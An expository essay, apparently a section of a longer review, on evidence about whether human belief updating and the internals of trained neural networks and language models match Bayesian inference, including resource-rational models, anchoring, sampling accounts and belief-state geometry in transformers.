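Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, found flaws in the psychologists' evidence and designed an experiment to avoid them. Its problems use balls drawn from bingo cages, so the experimenter knows every probability. Suppose cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, while cage B holds three of each. Someone picks a cage out of sight, draws a ball six times, putting it back each time, and gets four Ns and two Gs. The sample has the same proportions as cage A and is 1.4 times as probable from A as from B, so a person who ignores the base rate (how often each cage is picked) will answer A. But if the picker chooses A only one time in three, the cage is more likely to be B, by 59% to 41%.

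Grether confirmed the neglect for subjects who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but the evidence was less clear for the others. In Grether's later *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic*, subjects seemed to switch strategies between mathematically equivalent problems, depending on which balls they had seen.

Researchers now usually measure such departures with two weights:

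$$\log \frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \alpha \log \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)} + \beta \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Here $q$ is the probability a person reports after seeing the data. For a Bayesian who knows the set-up, both weights are 1. Base-rate neglect means $\beta$ is below 1. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the person underreacts to the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism.

*Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) pools the weights from experiments in which people watch coloured chips come out of one of two bags and repeatedly report which bag it probably is. The average weight was 0.47 on the evidence and 0.90 on the prior. The paper's own regressions on 127 observations from four papers gave 0.33 and 0.95. In these experiments people gave the prior almost full weight and the evidence less than half, which is nearly the reverse of what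 the experiment with engineers and lawyers seemed to show.

A gardener might give the prior a weight of 1 and the evidence a weight of 0.47. After seeing wet grass, the gardener would put the probability of rain at 0.55 instead of the correct 0.70, and would water a bed that doesn't need it.

### A price on changing one's mind

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose explaining such errors by applying Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to people. Their method extends John Anderson's rational analysis, which couldn't explain errors that come from mental limits because it assumed as few limits as possible. The researcher also specifies which mental operations are available and how much of a person's limited resources each one uses, then derives the best strategy given that resource use. Lieder and Griffiths also want to reduce the number of candidate explanations,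 since infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour.

Conservatism is one of the simplest cases. In the model that Zhu and colleagues propose, an agent wants its new belief $q$ to be close to the correct posterior $p$ but pays for moving away from its old belief $q_0$. It minimises

$$D(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda\, D(q \,\|\, q_0)$$

where $D$ is relative entropy and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of change. Collecting the logarithms turns this into $(1+\lambda)$ times the relative entropy between $q$ and a normalised version of $p^{1/(1+\lambda)} q_0^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$, plus a constant. The minimum is where the two are equal. Since $p$ is proportional to the likelihood $L$ times $q_0$, the two powers of $q_0$ add up to 1, which leaves

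$$q \propto L^{1/(1+\lambda)}\, q_0$$

The penalty $\lambda$ therefore reduces only the weight on the evidence and leaves the prior at full weight. An evidence weight of 0.47 corresponds to $\lambda = 1.13$. Zhu and colleagues also found that people give evidence less weight when it is more informative, and their model reproduces this if the agent has a fixed budget for each update. The 2025 version of the paper adds that several models of how people approximate Bayesian inference lead to similar predictions.

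The fit is imperfect. The pooled weight on the prior has a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91, which excludes the predicted value of 1 (though the interval in the re-analysis, 0.90 to 1.00, just reaches it). Base-rate neglect remains unexplained. The rule also never allows a weight above 1, so an agent that follows it can't over-react. But people do over-react to weak signals, according to *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026). In their account, people start from a rough idea of how strong signals usually are and adjust it too little for the particular signal, so they underestimate strong signals and overestimate weak ones.

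Another difficulty is that the agent in the model aims at the exact posterior, which it lacks the resources to compute. The formula describes the result an approximation might reach, but not a procedure for reaching it.

### Anchoring

Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Estimates stay too close to a starting value, or anchor, even when the anchor is obviously irrelevant.

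Lieder and Griffiths explain anchoring by proposing that people adjust their estimates in small steps and stop once another step is no longer worth the time. Suppose an anchor is 40 units too low, each step halves the remaining error, and being off by one unit is as bad as losing one second. If a step takes 2 seconds, four steps are worth taking, and the estimate ends up 2.5 units too low. If a step takes 6 seconds, only two are worth taking, which leaves the estimate 10 units too low. The remaining error is always on the anchor's side, so a sensible use of time produces a systematic bias.

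Even without knowing the exact costs, this account predicts that the bias should increase when time costs more and decrease when errors cost more. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this in 2018 with estimation tasks that varied the two costs independently. People adjusted less when time cost more and further when errors cost more, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenter. This is some of the better evidence for the programme, because the experimenters set the costs instead of inferring them from the errors. The experiments don't explain why people start from a random number on a wheel.

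A related model covers a second bias, the tendency to stick with one's previous answer. *Differences in Learning Across the Lifespan Emerge via Resource-Rational Computations* finds that both biases can come from an efficient way to update by sampling, and suggests that adjustments to the sampling could explain how learning changes with age.

### Deciding from very few samples

Sampling could also explain why people don't always choose the most likely outcome. If the probability of rain is 0.70, someone who wants to guess right as often as possible should say "rain" every time. In many experiments, people instead say it about 70% of the time. Edward Vul and colleagues suggested in *One and Done?* (2014) that each person imagines only one or a few cases, drawn with the right probabilities, and chooses the more common outcome among them.

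The table shows how this works for a guess about rain that is worth 1 if correct.

| Imagined cases | Correct guesses | Net gain if each case costs 0.01 | Net gain if each case costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 0.584 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 0.585 | 0.535 |
| 9 | 66.0% | 0.570 | 0.480 |

Someone who could calculate the answer without using any resources would be right 70% of the time. When each case takes the larger amount of resources, it is best to consider only one.

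Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, points out that this only shows that one sample can be better than several, and doesn't compare sampling with other methods. In one of Icard's simulations, agents saw 30 objects and then guessed a hidden feature of another. An agent that just counted how often the feature had occurred was right 65.4% of the time, while agents that tracked one, two or five sampled ways of grouping the objects were right between 62.5% and 64.2% of the time. The counting agent almost certainly needs less computation too, so a resource-rational analysis would favour it in that setting. After only three objects, all the sampling agents did better than the counting agent.

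The best number of samples also changes from one decision to the next. Icard simulated 100,000 random decisions with utilities between 0 and 100, deducting an average of 1.5 points per sample. Agents that always drew two or three samples averaged 67.4, and one that always drew nine averaged 61.1. An agent that first checked the deduction per sample and then used a crude rule to decide how many to draw averaged 68.5, even though using the rule added a deduction equal to one more sample. Vul and colleagues found that people also seem to adjust how many samples they draw.

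Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater used sampling to explain why people's stated probabilities conflict. In their "Bayesian sampler" (2020), the beliefs that generate the samples are perfectly coherent. But a person who has imagined only a few cases knows that a small sample is unreliable, and so reports a figure closer to one half. If an event occurs in $S$ of $N$ imagined cases, the person's estimate is

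$$\frac{S + b}{N + 2b}$$

where $b$ measures how strongly the person corrects for the small sample. Suppose $b = 1$, and consider the probability of a power cut tomorrow and the probability of a power cut caused by a storm. The person's underlying beliefs put these at 0.05 and 0.04. With ten imagined cases, the average estimate for a power cut is (0.5 + 1) / 12 = 0.125. The more specific event is harder to imagine, so the person considers only five cases, and the average estimate is (0.2 + 1) / 7 = 0.171. A storm-related power cut now seems more likely than a power cut of any kind.

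This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and no single probability distribution fits it. The model also predicts when people's estimates should be coherent. If they imagine equally many cases for each question, their estimates for an event and its opposite should sum to 1 on average. If they instead divide the possibilities into three, exactly one of which must happen, the three estimates should sum to more than 1.

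Sampling doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *Bias in Belief Updating* compares the Bayesian sampler with simple rules of thumb and reports that people's answers fall between the two. Only about half of the responses matched the rules of thumb.

### Paying attention and planning ahead

Rational inattention models assume that an agent acquires information at a cost and then uses it as a Bayesian. They have had mixed results in the laboratory. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh showed people displays of red and blue dots and paid them according to what they chose and how many dots were red. People attended more closely when more was at stake, broadly as the theory requires. But their choices did not fit the version of the theory that economists use most, in which the cost of information is proportional to the reduction in entropy.

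That cost depends on how much uncertainty the agent removes, regardless of how similar the possibilities look. Suppose the agent has to say whether most of 100 dots are red. It should be as accurate with 51 red dots as with 60, because the same answer earns the same reward. People are more accurate when the number of red dots is further from 50. Dean and Neligh got a better fit with a more flexible cost that makes similar displays harder to tell apart. That property is reasonable for a task like looking at dots, but the more flexible cost also gives the researcher more freedom to fit the data.

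In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) try to infer from people's behaviour how long they think. Researchers usually model an imperfect agent by adding random noise to the best choice, so that worse options are less likely. This makes a good move that is hard to find as likely as an equally good one that is obvious. Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the agent uses a specific search method that can stop at any time, and estimate how many steps best explain each choice. Testing every search length up to 100 steps takes little more work than running one 100-step search, because the longer search includes all the shorter ones.

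They first checked the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. It recovered the number of steps almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the noise model. They then applied it to people playing chess online. Stronger players seemed to search more, as did players with stronger opponents or more time on the clock.

Prediction improved much less for people than for the simulated agents. With players grouped by rating, the inferred-budget model predicted 44.2% of chess moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied how players search instead of how long, and 42.1% for a neural network that imitated players without searching. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the inferred-budget model did slightly worse than the noise model when rounds were grouped by difficulty, at 82.7%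 against 83.5%. The estimated budgets were still informative, since they suggested that players only considered how their listener would interpret a word in the hardest rounds.

### The transfer test

A person who behaves like a Bayesian on a familiar task may just have learned what to do in each situation. Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argue in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* that nearly optimal performance is therefore weak evidence for Bayesian inference.

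Suppose an agent has to estimate the position of an object from a noisy reading $x$. If both the positions and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average of the reading and the object's average position, which has the form $a + bx$ for fixed numbers $a$ and $b$. Icard simulated an agent that found these numbers by trial and error, without storing any probabilities. After about 100,000 trials, it performed indistinguishably from an agent that calculated the Bayesian answer.

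Maloney and Mamassian's remedy is to change part of the task and see whether behaviour changes appropriately before the agent has had time to relearn the task. Suppose carrying water to the vegetable bed now reduces utility by 2 units instead of 4. Watering is then worth 8, more than the 7 from leaving the bed alone after wet grass, so a Bayesian gardener starts watering every day. The moisture sensor with its pump keeps behaving as before until someone rewires it. The experimenter can also change the prior or the quality of the evidence. A large enough table of responses could pass any such test, but the agent would have needed a way to fill in the entries for situations it had never met.

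People have passed some of these tests. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Sato and Kording (2014) taught people to locate a target using cues that were sometimes reliable and sometimes not. After 400 trials, the experimenters changed how widely the target's position varied, and for the next 200 trials they showed only one of the two kinds of cue. When the other kind returned, people immediately gave it a different weight than before, although they had never practised using it with the new variability.

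Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder. Their 26 participants looked for a hidden octopus on a screen, guided by eight dots scattered around its position. White and black octopuses had different usual places, and one colour strayed further from its place than the other. The correct weight on the centre of the dots is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_d^2 / 8}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the spread of the octopus's positions and $\sigma_d$ is the spread of the dots. After three blocks of 300 trials, the experimenters introduced dots that were twice as spread out as any before. For the octopus that strayed further, the weight should have dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. People's weights did not fall significantly below those for the most scattered dots they already knew. In a second experiment, 12 people heard beforehand that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area and the other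 moves around. They did give the new dots less weight, though still far more than the formula allows.

The participants knew where the octopuses tended to be, since their guesses on trials without dots varied by about as much as the octopuses' real positions. But they relied too little on that knowledge when they had dots to look at. This is the opposite of the conservatism in the experiments with chips, and a penalty for changing one's mind can't explain it. Kiryakova and colleagues reproduced much of it with a model in which people weight the dots by how accurately they can judge the dots' centre, and ignore how unreliable that centre is as a guide to the octopus's position.

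Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, measured how well people applied what they had learned to new combinations of cues and priors, allowing for people's misjudgements. They used each person's earlier answers to estimate how much that person trusted the cues and the prior, then predicted how a Bayesian with those opinions would respond to a new combination. A score of 1 means the person's responses changed as much as predicted, and 0 means they didn't change. People who had learned two priors one after the other scored 0.59 on average, and people who had learned them mixed together scored 0.46, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, people did better with new cues whose reliability lay between those they had practised on than with cues outside that range, but they fell short of the Bayesian prediction in both cases.

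An agent that only looks up practised responses in a table should score 0, so these results are evidence against that explanation as well as against exact Bayesian inference. An average near one half could mean that everyone transfers about halfway, or that some people transfer fully and others hardly at all.

### Priors and costs chosen after the fact

Three well-known papers criticise how researchers draw Bayesian conclusions from such data. Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), argue that many Bayesian models leave out the mechanisms of the mind and that much of their success comes from the hypotheses the modeller gives them. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), argue that modellers can choose priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a non-Bayesian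 model fits equally well. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) collected many findings of suboptimal perception and proposed that researchers work out what people do instead of asking whether they are optimal.

The gardener who puts rain at 0.55 after wet grass shows how much freedom a modeller has. Each of these explanations fits that figure exactly:

| Explanation | Setting that fits | Probability of rain after wet grass | Prediction after dry grass |
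|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener expects less rain | Prior of 0.26 instead of 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| The gardener thinks wet grass is a weaker sign of rain | Wet after 71.5% of rainy nights and 39% of dry ones | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Changing beliefs is costly | $\lambda = 1.07$ | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Modellers reply that the framework is a language for stating theories, each of which can be wrong. Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues answered Bowers and Davis along these lines in 2012. The last column supports this reply, because a single dry morning would separate the three explanations if the modeller kept the setting that fitted the wet morning. The critics can answer that modellers often change the setting. If the gardener says 0.15 after dry grass, all three predictions fail, but some other wrong model would still fit both answers.

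Adding costs makes this worse unless someone measures them separately. Zhu and colleagues used their theory to explain why children's answers become more Bayesian with age. They assumed that the cost of computation falls in equal steps from 1 for preschoolers to 0.1 for adults, and the model reproduced the general trend. But nobody had measured those costs, and almost any theory with a parameter that improves with age would have reproduced the trend too. The anchoring experiments are much more convincing because the experimenters changed the costs directly and the theory predicted the direction of the effect.

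Researchers also disagree about more extreme cases. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued from behavioural data that human belief updating fundamentally conflicts with Bayes' rule. In *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, Haydar (2025) replies that the same behaviour does not undermine Bayesian accounts. No behaviour can settle such a dispute if modellers may always add another assumption. But behaviour can contradict a particular model whose priors and costs are fixed in advance, and it has contradicted several of the models above.

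### Has anyone tested stale stored values?

Nobody seems to have tested Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that people are inconsistent because they act on stored values that have gone out of date. The experiments above offer rival explanations for some of the same inconsistencies. In the Bayesian sampler, for instance, conflicting estimates come from small samples, not outdated values.

Psychologists have tested part of the idea in animals. In experiments from the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then paired the food with illness to make it unattractive. Rats with moderate training pressed the lever less afterwards, but rats with much longer training kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food. The gardener who kept the old value of seedlings after the price of tomatoes fell made the same kind of mistake. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter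 Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has one system that plans ahead and another that relies on stored values. The rat experiments show that behaviour can depend on outdated values, but they don't show how much of human incoherence comes from them.

Some evidence suggests that people store conclusions and discard the reasons for them. In *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning*, people combined visual clues over several trials to find a hidden target. A model in which they remembered their own earlier decisions explained their behaviour better than one in which they remembered the clues. Their learning did not carry over to a slightly different context. Storing conclusions in this way is close to the stored belief updates that Wentworth and Lorell mention, but the experiment didn't look for conflicts between stored beliefs.

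Faulty memory can cause similar trouble. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated agents that see an object, may forget it, and have to walk to the matching end of a maze. Each agent updates correctly on whatever it still remembers. An agent with a 40% chance of forgetting at each step spends longer looking at the object, and one with a 70% chance goes back to check. An observer who knows the maze and how forgetting works can estimate an agent's rate of forgetting from at most 100 steps of its behaviour. The method has not yet been tried on people.

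An experimenter could test directly for stale values by drawing on both lines of work. They could teach people the value of several intermediate steps towards a goal, change what the goal is worth, and then ask them to trade the steps. If people rely on stored values, they should repeat the same losing trade until something prompts them to think it through. If their inconsistency comes from small samples, their errors should vary between trials and continue after a single prompt.

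## What is inside systems that behave like Bayesian agents?

Psychologists have to infer a person's program from behaviour because nobody can read it directly. Theorists have worked out how much of an agent's model of the world an observer can recover this way. With artificial neural networks, researchers can also look inside and compare what they find with the Bayesian solution.

### Recovering a model from a policy

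In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that always sees which of finitely many states the world is in. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, and the agent can reach any state from any other. An observer can give the agent goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" or "repair the machine, or find an engineer". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence.

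They call the agent bounded if it has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ for goals up to some depth $n$. For every such goal, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time if the best possible policy succeeds 90% of the time. The definition doesn't require the agent to have probabilities or coherent preferences.

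Suppose an observer wants to estimate the probability that a sown seed becomes a seedling. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways, by sowing 100 times and getting a seedling at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The agent's actions show which of the two it is pursuing. If the true probability is 0.8, an optimal agent pursues "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to 79 and "at most $r$" from 80 onwards, because 80 is the median number of successes. The observer varies $r$, finds the switch at 80 and estimates the probability at about 80/100.

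A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, but the error in the estimate of a probability $p$ is never more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.8$ and a depth of 101, this is 0.08 if $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.18 if $\delta = 0.9$. At a depth of 10,001, it is below 0.02 even if $\delta = 0.9$. So we can recover an accurate model even from an agent that often fails at very long tasks, as long as it does at least a tenth as well as the best policy. This procedure recovers the world's true probabilities, whereas Savage's theorem recovers the agent's own beliefs, which may be false.

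The result fails for short-sighted agents, which are optimal only for goals they must reach on the very next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether two actions work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't put a useful limit on any of the probabilities from the agent's choices.

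They also tested the procedure on a trained agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the policy determines the model. It doesn't show that the agent's program stores the model in a recognisable form or plans with it, so it doesn't imply enumeration. It does limit how short the program can be. The same short algorithm recovers the model from every agent, so the agent's program and that algorithm together amount to a description of how the world works. The program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest equally accurate description of the world. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's condition that the world must have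 compressible structure, but their agent relies on latent variables, and the theorem covers only worlds that the agent fully observes.

### Two models behind the same behaviour

Richens and colleagues change the agent's goals but not the world. If the world changes, an observer may be unable to predict the agent even after watching it for a long time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. It knows exactly how often each treatment works and how the results correlate with patients' blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that always gives them good blood pressure.

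Two models of how the treatments work fit everything the AI has seen:

| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The two models make the same predictions for the 40% of ordinary patients who have good blood pressure. They differ in how they predict the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were good, a response the AI has never observed. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

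Bellot and colleagues also work out when the observer can rule a choice out. In this example, the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose A if

$$P_B(\text{good pressure, works}) + P_A(\text{good pressure, fails}) > 1$$

where the subscript is the treatment given. Here the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the test fails. If 90% of ordinary patients had good blood pressure, and B always worked for them while A worked for half, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.45 and the observer could rule out A. Behaviour is therefore a good guide to new circumstances only if they resemble circumstances that were already common.

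### Learning to count heads and tails

Amortised inference means doing the computationally heavy part of inference in advance, so that each later answer takes little computation. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post suggested that "amortised" describes real agents better than "cached". A cache suggests a list of remembered values, whereas a trained network runs a quick computation shaped by training. Training can't make an NP-hard policy easy to compute in every case, but many useful policies are not NP-hard.

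*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why such training leads to Bayesian behaviour. In its simplest example, a program picks a coin at random, with every bias equally likely, and tosses it ten times. Before each toss, a network that is never told the coin's bias gives a probability for heads. Its loss is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. After ten tosses, the program picks another coin.

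Consider all the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails. Coins that favour heads produce this beginning more often than coins that favour tails, and the next toss is heads in 3/5 of these sequences. This is exactly the Bayesian prediction after two heads and one tail. The training data therefore already contain the result of Bayes' rule, and the network only has to fit their frequencies. In general, if $P(\tau)$ is the probability of sequence $\tau$ averaged over all the coins, and the network gives it probability $\pi(\tau)$, the average loss is

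$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log \pi(\tau)$$

This is lowest when $\pi = P$, which means that the network predicts as a Bayesian would who knew how the program picks coins.

A running tally is enough to predict coin tosses, as it is for rolls of a biased die. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible numbers of heads. Ortega and colleagues used 100,000 sequences to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network had 20 memory cells. They plotted its memory after each possible beginning of a sequence, along the two directions in which the memory varied most. The points formed a grid very similar to the grid of heads and tails counts, although nobody had programmed the network to count.

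The argument depends on the network being large enough, training finding the best solution, and later coins coming from the same source. If the source changed and most coins favoured tails, the network would keep its old prior until someone retrained it. It could also make errors on sequences much longer than those it was trained on.

### Slot machines

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison more systematic, with ten prediction tasks and four decision tasks. The prediction tasks used coins, three-sided dice and two kinds of continuous measurement. In each decision task, an agent chooses 20 times between two slot machines with unknown payouts. These tasks are harder because the agent has to weigh the reward it expects now against what it could learn from trying the other machine.

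If each machine either pays or doesn't, there are about 1.5 trillion possible histories of up to 20 plays. The Bayes-optimal policy depends only on how often each machine has paid and failed to pay. These four counts have only 10,626 possible combinations, so Mikulik and colleagues could calculate the policy and compare the networks with it. They trained ten networks for every task. Each network had three layers, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for the slot machines.

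Across 500 test episodes per task, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents. To compare the internals, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that their outputs always agree. They trained a separate network to translate the states, then measured how much the outputs differed.

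The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent accurately, probably because they store more information than they need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so they lead to the same state in the Bayes-optimal agent. Training doesn't reward a network for discarding the order, so the network may end in a different state after each sequence, and then no single network state corresponds to the Bayes-optimal agent's state.

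Some of the internal measurements are weaker evidence than they look. In the slot machine tasks, even untrained networks often had states that translated well into the Bayes-optimal agent's states, because a large random network gives nearly every history its own state. The agreement between outputs is more informative. All 14 tasks have Bayes-optimal solutions that people could already calculate efficiently, so the experiments show that training can find a compact Bayesian program where one exists, but not that one exists for harder problems.

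### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The networks above are recurrent, but current language models are transformers, which process a whole stretch of text through a series of layers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. To predict it as well as possible, an agent has to keep track of its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the next one after symbol $x$ as

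$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one given state to another while emitting $x$. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, used to make the new probabilities sum to 1.

When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. For one such process, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per position to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear formula to convert those 64 numbers into the correct belief state, and its outputs reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

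A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an agent has to remember it to predict the third. The transformer's internal states differed even when the next-symbol predictions were the same but the belief states were not. Distances between its internal states matched distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). For this process, the belief states were spread over several layers, with no single layer containing them all.

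Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses these states to carry out Bayes' rule. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Two programs with the same Bayesian policy can therefore differ even at this level, so failing to find the triangle doesn't show that the behaviour isn't Bayesian.

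### Large language models

A large language model can adapt to examples in its input without further training, and many researchers have suggested that it does so by approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this suggestion using a property of any Bayesian agent that considers the order of the data irrelevant. Suppose such an agent has seen 30 heads in 50 tosses and gives heads a probability of 31/52. If it generates more tosses from its own predictions and adds them to the data, its later predictions must still average 31/52, because it can't learn anything about the coin from tosses it made up.

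Falck and colleagues showed 50 coin tosses to models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. When the models generated 25 further tosses, most passed the test, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, more of them drifted away from their original predictions. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both models tested on descriptions of patients' symptoms failed. They concluded that this kind of learning is not Bayesian.

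That conclusion is a little too strong. A model that predicts one symbol at a time gives a probability to every possible sequence, and its predictions follow from those probabilities by ordinary conditioning. In that sense it is always Bayesian about sequences. The tests show that it doesn't treat coin tosses the way a Bayesian would if they knew the order was irrelevant. That is still a failing in a system that has to analyse coin tosses or clinical trials.

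Later models do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran and colleagues, 2025) compared models from five families that had been through only the first stage of training, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models on guessing an animal from yes-or-no questions and on classifying imaginary proteins from laboratory measurements. The set of proteins was new each time, with invented names and random probabilities, so the models could not rely on remembered facts.

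The models generally violated Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but when they used it, they calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler protein worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated probabilities that have no exact formula. Simulation can estimate these probabilities, so they are not hard in the sense of NP-hard. Amortised inference does most of its computation during training, whereas these models became more Bayesian by computing more after they received the question. When a model writes code, the program that produces its policy includes the inference method in that code.

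The models also have to act on their beliefs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes language-model agents as picking a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and then acting as if it were true. A gardener who did this after seeing wet grass would leave the bed unwatered 70% of the time and water it otherwise, averaging 6.7 units instead of 7. Kang cites other experiments in which models' choices did not match the probabilities they stated.

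### Do the toy results carry over?

Commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's post disagreed about how far such findings apply to real language models. One wrote that transformers seem to do a small step of learning inside their layers each time they run, using abstractions prepared during training. Another doubted that this holds beyond toy models trained on toy tasks, and thought the evidence came from a shallow, simplified transformer trained only to fit straight lines to data.

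Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since tested a related claim on six ordinary language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed and so unlikely to appear in the training data. A linear formula could recover the correct belief states from the language models' internal activity over the last 5,000 letters. The best $R^2$ for each combination of language model and hidden Markov model was between 0.83 and 0.99.

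They also changed the activity directly, which Shai and colleagues had not done. Predictions stayed about as good when they replaced the part that represents the belief state with the correct values, but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated belief state. This shows that the models use this part of their activity to predict.

This is good evidence that training on ordinary text can produce belief states for an unfamiliar process. But the match to Bayesian behaviour is approximate. The models' predictions stopped improving only after 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and by then the largest model typically predicted only about as well as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. On some processes, the smallest model did no better than a rule that uses only the last letter. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well.

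The processes studied so far are simple, with two or three symbols and belief states that researchers can calculate exactly. A full belief state for ordinary language or a realistic board game would need far more numbers than a transformer can store at each position. The transformer must therefore compress any belief state it holds in these domains, and researchers don't yet know what the compression leaves out.
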